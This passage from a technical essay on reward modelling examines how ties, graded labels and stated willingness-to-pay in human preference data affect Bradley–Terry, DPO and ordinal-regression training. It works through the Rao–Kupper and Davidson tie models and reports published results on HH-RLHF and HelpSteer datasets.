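The odds of the first answer winning rather than the second are e^(d/2)/e^(−d/2) = e^d, whatever the value of ν. Given that a comparison is not a tie, the first answer therefore wins with exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) list this among the model's main properties in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*. With d = 1 and ν = 4, the first answer wins 26% of the time, the second wins 10%, and 64% are ties. The first answer wins 73% of the judgements that are not ties, which corresponds to the correct gap of 1. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer would give a gap of 0.34.

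Under Davidson's model, dropping ties therefore doesn't bias the estimated gap, but it does lose information, especially when one answer is much better. If ν is known and 100 annotators judge a pair with a gap of 1, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.35 with the ties and 0.38 without them. For a gap of 3, it is about 0.36 with the ties and 0.64 without them.

Whether to split or drop ties depends on which model describes annotators better. Let τ be the share of judgements that are ties when two answers are equally good. For small gaps, the formulas simplify to this:

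| What the developer does | Under Rao–Kupper | Under Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the ties | gap shrinks by a fraction τ² | gap shrinks by a fraction τ |
| Drops the ties | gap grows by a fraction τ | gap is correct |

When ties are rare, τ² is tiny, and splitting them barely changes the estimates if annotators behave as Rao and Kupper assumed. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) includes an example. Researchers asked 303 students in Vienna which of two foreign universities they would rather visit, for all 15 pairs of six universities, and about 11% of the answers were "no preference". Cattelan fitted Thurstone's model with the ties split, and then Glenn and David's version with a threshold. Both gave the same ranking, and London's lead over Stockholm, the least popular choice, was 0.982 with the ties split and 0.998 with the threshold. The fitted threshold implies that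 students would be undecided between two equally attractive universities about 12% of the time, and 0.12² is 1.4%, close to the 1.6% by which splitting shrank London's lead. Cattelan warns that the results can differ more when ties are common.

Data with repeated judgements could show which model fits better, because the two predict different rates of ties between very unequal answers. At a gap of 5, Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 5 predicts 3% ties, and Davidson's with ν = 4 predicts 25%.

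Davidson's model is also convenient because it splits into two steps, first whether there is a tie and then, if not, which option wins. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, use a model with this structure for language-model judges. The judge first either mentions or omits a feature, such as years of experience in a cover letter. If the judge mentions it, the model gives the chance that each letter comes out stronger. Omitting a feature counts as evidence that the two letters differ little on it. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) fits Davidson's model to experts' comparisons of paintings and jointly estimates ν and the quality of each painting.

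### Whether undecided annotators really guess

Whether forced choices shrink the reward gap depends on how annotators choose when they have no preference. In Rao and Kupper's account, an annotator who declares a tie still feels a difference, but it is below the threshold. Of the 58 annotators in 100 who would call the example a tie, 38 slightly favour the better answer and 20 slightly favour the worse one. If they all follow that slight feeling when forced to choose, the better answer gets 35 + 38 = 73 votes, and Bradley–Terry recovers the true gap of 1. The gap shrinks to 0.58 only if they ignore the feeling and guess.

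Defenders of the forced choice can therefore accept that annotators have thresholds and still deny that forcing a choice does harm. An experiment could settle this by asking annotators who have just answered "no preference" to pick an answer anyway. In this example, forcing a choice does no harm if 65% of them pick the better answer, but shrinks the gap to 0.58 if only 50% do.

Even if forcing a choice causes no bias, allowing "no preference" makes large gaps easier to measure. When one answer is 5 better than the other, measuring the gap to within about 0.5 takes about 2,400 forced choices. If annotators can also answer "no preference", they do so in 3% of judgements on the same pair. These ties are more common than wins for the worse answer, and their frequency also depends on the gap, so about 500 judgements would be enough if θ is known. For a gap of 1, the saving is modest, from about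 80 judgements to about 60.

### The bias theorem and its tests

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that undecided annotators guess, and work out the consequences for reward models. They suspect that many pairs in existing datasets are really ties. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, one user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. In one answer the chatbot asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and in the other it asks what kind of program the user is looking for. The dataset labels one answer as preferred, although ten reward models trained on it gave the pair an average difference in reward of 0.0027.

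If annotators follow Rao and Kupper's model and guess when undecided, the share of choices that go to the first answer is P(first) + ½P(tie). Setting this equal to the Bradley–Terry probability and solving gives

fitted gap = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to d, so the fitted gap is too small, and collecting more forced choices doesn't help. The size of the error never exceeds

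log[(1 + θ²) / 2θ]

which is 0.22 for θ = 2, 0.96 for θ = 5 and 1.62 for θ = 10. The formula treats each pair separately. It can't hold exactly when several answers to one prompt are compared with each other, because the shrunken gaps don't add up.

Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, they treat the reward model's current gap for a pair as a shrunken gap, solve the formula for the true gap, and put that larger number into the Bradley–Terry loss. This appears to work in the wrong direction. In the example with a true gap of 1, 64% of the labels favour the first answer, so the loss is lowest when the number inside it is 0.58. With the correction, the model's own gap is only 0.33 at that point, which is further from the true gap than the 0.58 it would reach without the correction. Shrinking the model's gap before calculating the loss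 would work, since a gap of 1 would then become 0.58 and match the labels.

The correction still improved results in the experiments. For a small model, Pythia-160M, accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs rose from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% with θ = 5. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so the improvement isn't evidence that the reward gaps became more accurate. A larger model trained with the correction, Pythia-2.8B, beat one trained with ordinary DPO in 56% of decided comparisons when Llama 3 70B judged the answers, and in 54% when Qwen2 72B did.

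Two other experiments tested training with ties. In a simulation with known rewards and labels generated by Rao and Kupper's model, a reward model trained with the tie formula estimated reward gaps more accurately than one trained with Bradley–Terry on randomly split ties. The average errors differed by only 0.02 to 0.04, although the possible bias was much larger. For a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues asked Llama and Qwen whether the two answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good, because human-labelled datasets with ties were too scarce and new annotation was too expensive. They used one model as the labeller and the other as the judge of the trained models. DPO with the tie formula did better against ordinary DPO as the share of ties in the training data rose, and clearly won when all the pairs were ties.

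Those training sets contained far more ties than the full dataset, in which Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2%). With the θ of 5 that Liu and colleagues used, even a pair with a reward gap of 3 should be a tie 19% of the time. Either the language models had much lower thresholds, or they didn't apply a threshold to the gap at all. The experiment supports using a tie formula when a dataset has many ties, but it doesn't show how often people would choose "no preference" on these pairs, or how much existing human labels understate the gaps.

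### How developers treat ties

Many developers throw ties away. Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO on pairs in which annotators found one response "better" or "significantly better", and discarded pairs of similar responses. The developers of Qwen2 generated several responses to each prompt and kept only the two that their reward model scored highest and lowest. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) give both examples in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* and consider the practice wasteful, since annotators have already judged these pairs.

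The other common treatment is a soft label of one half. Christiano and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which helped establish the method that chatbot developers later adopted. People watched two short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and could answer that the clips were equally good, which gave each clip half of the label. If they answered that they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out. *OSCAR* (2026) codes 1,689 human votes on the answers of six chatbots as 1, 0 or ½ and fits a Bradley–Terry model to get a reference ranking.

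On average, a label of one half shrinks the reward gaps as much as splitting ties at random, but without the extra noise. The slides *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010) call half a win for each side a "crude" alternative to a proper tie model, but it can be enough for ranking. Firth and colleagues note that when every option is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks them exactly as a league table would, with two points for a win and one for a tie. A Bradley–Terry model with half-wins gives the same order.

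The third possibility is to replace the Bradley–Terry formula in the loss with Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's. Each tied pair then adds a term, −log P(tie), that is lowest when the two rewards are equal. The table gives the pull of a single label on the current reward gap under each treatment. A positive number means the label widens the gap in favour of the first answer, and a negative number means it narrows the gap.

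| Treatment | Tie, current gap 1 | Tie, current gap 3 | Win for first, current gap 1 | Win for first, current gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Label ties ½ | −0.23 | −0.45 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 5 | −0.28 | −0.79 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Davidson, ν = 4 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Labelling a tie as one half moves the gap between the two answers' scores towards zero without changing the effect of a win. The tie formulas avoid shrinking the gaps by also increasing the effect of a win. An annotator who picks the first answer when "no preference" is available gives stronger evidence of a difference. Under Rao and Kupper's formula, a tie has the largest effect when the model had scored the two answers very differently, since the formula gives such ties a low probability.

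### Ties in DPO

Chen and colleagues put both formulas into DPO. They set θ to 3 and chose Davidson's parameter to match, so that equally good answers would tie half the time. For a translation task, they had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a pair with a clear winner, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For a summarisation task, they trained a model with ordinary DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie.

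Ordinary DPO did worse when the tied pairs were added with the marginally better answer labelled as the winner. When either tie formula was used with the added ties, the models performed about as well as models trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the starting model.

The experiments also showed that discarding ties can make a model overconfident. On held-out tied pairs, with β at 0.1, the reward gaps of a DPO model trained only on clear pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so the model usually gave one of two equally good translations a near-certain chance of winning. Training with Rao and Kupper's formula reduced the standard deviation to 1.3. When the researchers used the gaps to sort held-out pairs into wins and ties, the model trained on clear pairs correctly identified 33% of the ties, and the one trained with the formula identified 72%. Dropping ties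 may leave the estimated gap unbiased for a pair that people have judged many times, as it does under Davidson's model, but it gives a neural network little information about which differences don't matter.

These ties came from automatic scores, not from annotators, and by construction they made up half of the translation data, a much larger share than either language model found in HH-RLHF. Chen and colleagues also compared the tie formulas with a version of DPO that labelled ties as wins. Labelling ties as one half would have given a stronger baseline because, like the tie formulas, it pulls the gap on tied pairs towards zero.

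A tie formula doesn't limit the gap between two videos' scores when one is the obvious winner. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reward Lightning* when they trained a reward model for generated videos, using some pairs that compared a real video with a generated one. The loss kept widening the gap on these easy pairs, and the model learned superficial signs of real footage and less about the fine differences between generated videos. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by capping the gap on easy pairs at the running average of the gap on hard pairs.

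### "About equal" in robot learning

Researchers who teach robots from comparisons face the same problem, and they can also choose which comparison to ask for next. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık and colleagues showed people two possible robot movements and let them answer "about equal". Their model of the answers has the same form as Rao and Kupper's, with log θ as the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive.

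They also used this model to select the questions. A good question has an answer that is hard to predict from the data so far but would be easy to predict for anyone who knew the person's true reward. Two nearly identical movements make a bad question, because a forced choice between them would be unpredictable even if the reward were known exactly. Some earlier methods for choosing questions were based only on how uncertain the answer was, so they could ask people to choose between movements that looked the same. With few questions and a person waiting to answer each one, avoiding such pairs is probably more useful than recording them as ties afterwards.

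### The cost of a third answer

A forced choice carries at most 1 bit of information, and a three-valued label carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Each reaches its maximum only when all its possible answers are equally common. In the example with a gap of 1 and θ = 5, the three-valued label carries about 1.25 bits, compared with 0.84 for a forced choice that splits 73 to 27. Much of that information is about the annotator's noise, but the three-valued label also carries more information about the reward gap, as the sample sizes above showed.

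The extra answer also gives annotators an easy way to avoid effort. Comparing two long answers about tax law takes work, and "no preference" is hard to prove wrong. If one annotator in five chooses it without reading, ties rise from 3% to 22% of the labels for a pair with a true gap of 5. Rao and Kupper's model, still with θ = 5, then estimates the gap as 2.9, and labelling ties as one half gives 2.1. Dropping ties gives the same estimate as before, because lazy annotators reduce both answers' wins by the same proportion. Careless ties therefore do more damage to methods that rely more on ties. Developers can detect some of this carelessness by including pairs with an obvious winner, on which a careful annotator would almost never declare a tie.

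Even careful annotators may have different thresholds for declaring a tie, as Llama and Qwen did when one found four times as many ties as the other in the same data. Using a single θ for everyone would then count a cautious annotator's ties as evidence of smaller gaps in reward. Cattelan describes models that give people different thresholds but the same underlying rewards, which solves this problem if each annotator judges enough pairs to estimate their threshold. Under these models, a tie still means that the two options are close in reward, but annotators can declare ties for other reasons, such as being unable to weigh a more accurate answer against a clearer one.

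## The case for graded labels

A "no preference" option separates near-ties from clear wins, but all the clear wins still get the same label. Annotators can often tell whether an answer is much better or only slightly better, and a graded label lets them record this.

Grades are most useful when each pair gets only one or a few judgements, which is too few to estimate the strength of preference from how often annotators choose each answer. Grading should also add little time, because annotators spend most of their time reading the answers. A developer who distrusts the grades can still discard them and keep only which answer was preferred. Lambert describes this as the most common practice, but adds that using the strength of preference has improved some models.

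Several datasets already record grades. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released 7,118 pairs labelled on the six-step scale that HelpSteer3-Preference later reused, with written definitions:

- "Slightly better" covers minor differences and matters of taste between answers that are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well.
- "Better" usually means a clear winner over an answer that is still acceptable.
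- "Much better" covers large differences, such as a correct answer against an incorrect one.

The annotators also scored each answer's helpfulness separately. The difference between the two scores correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference. The same people gave the scores and the preferences, so the correlation is evidence that the grades fit their other judgements, not that other people would give the same grades. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the annotators consistently preferred one answer, which separate scores would have missed.

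### Margins, weights and soft labels

Write σ(d) for the Bradley–Terry probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other. The ordinary loss is −log σ(d). Developers have adjusted it for grades in three ways:

Margin: −log σ(d − m)

Weight: −w · log σ(d)

Soft label: −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

Meta used a margin in *Llama 2* (2023), Wang and colleagues introduced the weight, and Apple introduced the graded soft label in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024). The last column shows Apple's soft labels converted into reward gaps with the formula log[p/(1 − p)].

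| Grade | Margin m (Llama 2) | Weight w (HelpSteer2-Preference) | Soft label p (Apple) | Reward gap implied by p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much or significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | not on the scale | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Using a margin treats each grade as a minimum lead in reward. With a margin of 3, the reward for a "much better" answer has to be 3 higher than the other answer's before the loss falls to 0.69, the loss for equal rewards without a margin. The margin sets no maximum, so the loss on a "slightly better" pair keeps falling as the gap grows, even though an annotator who felt a gap of 10 would surely have chosen a stronger grade.

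Giving a pair a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it in the dataset three times. Weighting is based on the assumption that mistakes about strong preferences matter more, but it doesn't set a target for the gap. If the model fits all its training pairs well enough, a "slightly better" pair can end up with as large a gap as a "much better" one.

Using soft labels means assuming that each grade corresponds to a choice rate. Under Apple's settings, "slightly better" means that 75% of people would choose the preferred answer. Soft labels are the only adjustment that can narrow a score gap in favour of the preferred answer. If the current gap on a "slightly better" pair is 3, training lowers it towards 1.1.

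These assumptions lead to very different estimates from the same labels. Suppose 100 people judge one pair, 73 prefer the first answer, 27 prefer the second, and all use the same grade. The table gives the gap that minimizes each loss.

| Loss | 73 to 27, all "slightly better" | 73 to 27, all "much better" | 100 to 0, all "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 1.0 | 1.0 | no limit |
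| Margin | 1.6 | 3.5 | no limit |
| Weight | 1.0 | 1.0 | no limit |
| Soft label | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The soft label makes the gap in the first column too small because it counts disagreement twice. Each vote for the first answer becomes 0.75 and each vote for the second becomes 0.25, so the average is 0.615 instead of 0.73. The margin makes the gap too large because it adds a required lead to the gap the votes already imply.

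### Results with the three adjustments

Meta also tried smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. According to *Llama 2*, the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference, and the larger margin helped more. It also changed the distribution of the rewards, to which some reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive. Meta dropped the margin a year later because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvement diminished as the amount of data grew.

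Other results with margins are also mixed. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) found no consistent improvement from a margin, or from label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated the strength of each preference instead of asking annotators for it. Adding a margin based on this estimate to all the data improved the reward model. On the strongest preferences, a margin alone helped little because the rewards were already far apart, but combining it with soft labels worked well.

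Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary loss, the loss with a margin and the weighted loss on the same data. Their reward models scored 91.5%, 91.5% and 92.7% respectively on RewardBench. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores, the results were 92.7%, 93.0% and 93.7%. The weighted loss scored highest both times, by about a point. They also trained policies with DPO versions of all three losses, which scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, with error bars of about 3 points either way.

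Apple found that its soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin. Apple's annotators also graded each answer on its own for truthfulness, harmlessness, length and how well it followed instructions, and the reward model learned to predict those grades along with the preference. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple kept both the preference loss and the separate grades for later models.

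### The wisdom of the crowd

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give a theoretical argument for soft labels. They turn each grade into a number from 0 to 1 and assume that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Similarly, the assumption can hold even if individual annotators are far off, as long as their errors cancel.

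If the assumption holds, changing the scale doesn't change the expected loss, because the log-loss is linear in the label. Forced choices and graded labels would therefore lead to the same reward model if data were unlimited. With limited data, grades have the advantage of being less noisy. Suppose 73% of people prefer the first answer, and annotators use only the two steps on either side of 0.73:

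| Possible labels | Labels given | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 27% give 0, 73% give 1 | 0.197 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 54% give 0.5, 46% give 1 | 0.062 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 8% give 0.5, 92% give 0.75 | 0.005 |

All three rows average 0.73. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that any scale meeting their assumption has a Rademacher complexity no higher than that of forced choices. Rademacher complexity measures how closely a family of models can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a better guarantee of performance on new data. The theorem doesn't show that five steps are always better than three.

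The assumption is demanding because annotators must report what people in general think instead of what they think themselves. In the last row of the table, no annotator favours the second answer, although 27% of the population prefers it. Liu, Pan and colleagues accept this requirement and propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. If annotators report their own preferences instead, the average need not be 0.73, and in the earlier example it was 0.615.

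Their experiments could not test the assumption because the labels met it by construction. A large reward model supplied the "true" choice rates, from which the researchers drew both forced choices and graded labels. Graded labels raised scores on RewardBench, and most of the gain came from adding the middle label. A reward model built on a small Llama model scored 76.7% with forced choices, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. One built on a small Gemma model scored 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%.

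Liu, Pan and colleagues also argue against extending Rao and Kupper's tie model to more grades. They say that a reward model does not need to predict ties, and that each extra grade would add another threshold for the developer to tune.

### Thresholds on the reward gap

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the thresholds from the labels, together with the rewards, so the thresholds don't have to be tuned by hand. They object that margins, weights and soft labels are chosen by intuition, with no model of how an annotator decides on a grade.

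Their model is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. As in Rao and Kupper's model, the felt difference is the true gap d plus logistic noise. Thresholds divide the possible differences into segments, and the label depends on the segment in which the felt difference falls. For levels from −3 (second much better) to 3 (first much better), the model needs six thresholds, in increasing order:

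ζ₋₃ < ζ₋₂ < ζ₋₁ < ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃

The segment between ζ₋₁ and ζ₁ means "about equal". The chance that the felt difference exceeds a threshold ζ is σ(d − ζ), and subtracting neighbouring chances gives the probability of each level:

P(3) = σ(d − ζ₃)

P(2) = σ(d − ζ₂) − σ(d − ζ₃)

P(1) = σ(d − ζ₁) − σ(d − ζ₂)

P(0) = σ(d − ζ₋₁) − σ(d − ζ₁)

The negative levels follow the same pattern, and P(−3) is the remaining probability. Training minimises −log P(observed level). The table shows the predicted labels for invented thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

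| True gap | Second better, any grade | About equal | First slightly better | First better | First much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| 3 | 3% | 5% | 11% | 32% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 2% | 9% | 88% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.3% |

If the thresholds are known, about 150 graded judgements are enough to estimate a gap of 5 to within about 0.5. The same precision takes about 2,400 forced choices, or 500 judgements with a "no preference" option and θ = 5. A gap of 8 still needs about 2,400 graded judgements, because nearly everyone picks the top grade when the gap is far above the top threshold, here 3. Grading therefore extends the range of gaps that labels can measure by roughly the value of that threshold.

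With only one level on each side, and thresholds at −log θ and log θ, the first answer wins with probability

σ(d − log θ) = e^d / (e^d + θ)

which is exactly Rao and Kupper's formula. The three-valued label is therefore the smallest graded scale, and anyone who accepts a threshold for ties already accepts the main idea behind grades.

The margin loss is flawed because it leaves out the upper thresholds that the ordinal model gives to every grade below the top one. For the top grade, which has no upper threshold, the ordinal loss is −log σ(d − ζ₃), which is the margin loss with m = ζ₃. For a lower grade such as "slightly better", the margin loss never penalises a gap for being too large.

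### Keeping the thresholds finite

Without a further constraint, training can lower the loss indefinitely by scaling up the gaps and thresholds together. For example, if a "slightly better" pair has a gap of 1 between thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, the probability of its label is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5), or 24%. Multiplying the gap and both thresholds by 4 raises the probability to σ(2) − σ(−2), or 76%, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when every training pair already has its gap in the right segment, scaling everything up always reduces the loss, so there is no finite solution. Unanimous forced choices cause the same problem in the Bradley–Terry model.

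They remedy this by adding λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This also restrains the rewards, since the gaps between rewards have to line up with the thresholds. In training runs with λ = 0 the thresholds kept growing, and values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. Developers therefore still have to choose λ by hand, even though the thresholds are learned. When the model can fit nearly every label, λ largely determines the scale of the rewards.

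Developers can also require the thresholds to be symmetric, with ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ, which leaves three to learn instead of six. This is appropriate if swapping the two answers would only reverse the label. Any asymmetry would have to come from the positions of the answers. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that annotators might be more cautious about strongly endorsing an answer than about strongly criticising one, but "first much better" does both. There is slight evidence of a position effect in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the second answer won 41.6% of pairs and the first 36.5%, although Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

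Afsharrad and colleagues also tested an all-threshold loss. It adds a separate penalty for each threshold when the gap is on the wrong side of it or too close to it, rather than modelling the probability of each label. A gap several segments from the right one therefore gets a much larger penalty than one just outside it.

### How well ordinal regression works

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, starting from versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. The table shows scores averaged over the six combinations of dataset and base model.

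| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordinal regression, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |

Symmetric ordinal regression scores highest on average, but the results are mixed, especially on RM-Bench. On that benchmark, a simple margin scored higher with Llama on HelpSteer2 (65.7% to 65.1%) and with Mistral on HelpSteer3 (62.0% to 60.1%). On RewardBench, the weight or the soft label scored higher than symmetric ordinal regression in three of the six combinations.

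Every run used the same random seed, so the scores don't directly measure how much results vary by chance. An experiment with corrupted labels suggests that results vary by several points. The researchers moved different shares of the HelpSteer2 labels one level up or down at random and retrained the Llama model. Its RewardBench score was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.8% with three-quarters of them moved, and 84.6% with all of them moved. More corruption should not improve the score, so a lead of one or two points in the table could easily be due to chance.

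Afsharrad and colleagues take this experiment as evidence that their method is robust to annotators who misjudge the scale. The experiment also weakens the case for fine grades. If a reward model ranks answers about as well when every grade is off by one, the exact grade can't contribute much to the ranking. Which answer the label favours matters far more. Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered the score to 75.7%.

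In a separate comparison with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, using Llama and HelpSteer2, symmetric ordinal regression cut errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. When the models ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap in favour of the worse answer fell from 3.8 to 0.5. This second improvement is hard to interpret, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small and nothing similar limits the Bradley–Terry model's, so the two models' rewards may be on very different scales.

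The ordinal model can also predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead fitted thresholds to the reward gaps of models already trained with a margin, a weight or soft labels, the best model came within one level only 48.7% of the time. They take this as evidence that a model has to learn rewards and thresholds together.

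That comparison is weaker than it looks. About 55% of all HelpSteer2 labels are −1, 0 or 1, so always guessing 0 should do better than any of the models with thresholds added later. The researchers fitted those thresholds on pairs the models had already trained on, where the gaps were probably wider than on new pairs. A fairer test would fit the thresholds on new pairs. The ordinal model's 72.5% is still a clear improvement on always guessing 0.

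As in HelpSteer3-Preference, a 0 in these labels comes only from averaging conflicting labels, which happened in 22% of pairs. The ordinal model treats these pairs as if an annotator had felt almost no difference, when several annotators had disagreed about which response was better.

### Grades in the reward model's output

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) moves the ordered scale from the labels to the reward model's output. Instead of a single reward, the model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The chance that the first answer wins is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the second answer's. An answer that might be excellent or terrible gets a wide distribution, and a single reward couldn't represent that uncertainty.

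This model can learn from forced choices alone, but the paper also tests a version that uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for individual answers. The extra labels made little difference to accuracy. Adding them changed the average score over four benchmarks from 74.2% to 73.9% with a 32-billion-parameter base model, and from 73.1% to 73.8% with a 72-billion-parameter one.

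## The case for measuring strength on a continuous scale

Grades separate strong preferences from mild ones, but every gap above the top threshold gets the same grade. An annotator might choose "much better" both for a correct drug dose over a lethal one and for a full answer over a half-finished one. On a continuous scale, the annotator could record that the first gap is far wider.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers need to measure how strong preferences are because training has to trade better responses on some prompts for worse ones on others. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and a rival model has better wording on two others. Counting wins puts the rival ahead by 2 to 1. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in wording is worth 0.2, the first model is ahead by 100 to 0.4.

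Such trade-offs happen in ordinary training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer who has preferences between whole models. If these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, they rank each model π by

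U(π) = the sum, over all prompts x and answers y, of π(y|x) · r(x,y)

Another set of rewards r′ gives the same ranking of models only if r′(x,y) = a · r(x,y) + b(x), with a > 0. Each prompt can have its own constant b(x), but all prompts must share one scale a. Forced choices between answers to the same prompt don't determine that shared scale. Doubling every reward on only one prompt would change no label, but it could change which model is best.

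According to the theorem, no algorithm that uses only such labels can pick the developer's favourite available model for every possible set of preferences. The proof needs only two models, two prompts and two developers. The numbers here are invented.

| Developer | Dosage prompt: A's answer is better by | Spelling prompt: B's answer is better by | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a medical assistant | 100 | 0.2 | A |
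| Makes a proofreading tool | 0.1 | 0.2 | B |

Both developers prefer A's answer on the first prompt and B's on the second, so their labels are identical no matter how many they give. An algorithm given identical data must return the same model to both, so one developer gets the model they didn't want.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof assumes that a developer who judges the same pair repeatedly always gives the same answer. Estimating strength from choice frequencies requires the answers to vary. Suppose the first developer favours A's answer by 2 on one pair and B's by 1 on another, while the second favours A's by 1 and B's by 2 on the same pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first developer chooses A's answers 88% and 27% of the time, and the second chooses them 73% and 12% of the time. The two datasets now differ, and enough repeated judgements would show which model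 each developer prefers.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore need a separate argument against choice frequencies. They point to two familiar problems, near-unanimous choices and datasets with only one judgement per pair. Both are good reasons to distrust the estimates, but they concern the quality of the data, and the theorem does not strengthen them.

The theorem also covers preferences that follow no pattern from one prompt to the next, though real preferences usually follow some pattern. A developer could ask annotators to compare an answer that has the right dose but a spelling mistake with one that has the wrong dose but perfect spelling. A forced choice on that pair shows which fault matters more, and if each fault matters about as much on one prompt as on another, a reward model can generalize the result to other prompts. How often ordinary labels lead to the wrong model is an empirical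 question.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to measure the strength of a preference by willingness to pay, as economists do. Annotators choose the better answer and then state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum prefer money to a rating scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, which isn't necessarily true of ratings of 5 and 1.

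Let w be the stated sum and d the reward gap between the better answer and the worse one. The loss for a pair is

(d − w)²

This trains a reward model. Replacing d with the DPO expression for the gap trains the policy directly, a method Whitfill and Slocum call cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO). The loss has the same form as IPO's, except that IPO uses one target for every pair, as if all annotators had named the same price. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximising the fitted reward always selects the developer's favourite model if the data are unlimited and the sums match the true gaps.

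Squared error is more sensitive to mistakes than log-loss. If four annotators would pay $1 for an improvement and a fifth types 10 by accident, minimizing squared error gives a fitted gap of 2.8, the average of the five answers. With log-loss, the gradient from a single binary label with respect to the gap never exceeds 1 in magnitude.

Five annotators priced more than 25,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and reported that naming a price added roughly 6–10% to the time each pair took. One pair with a high value, 6.34, contained a full answer about data structures and the text "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error. Another pair, with a value of 0.13, contained two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family".

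### How far to trust the prices

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with CDPO and another with DPO, then tested how closely each model's implied reward gaps matched the stated sums for new pairs. The CDPO model's mean squared error was 56% lower. The sums evidently contain some information a model can learn, since training on pure noise would not have helped it predict new sums.

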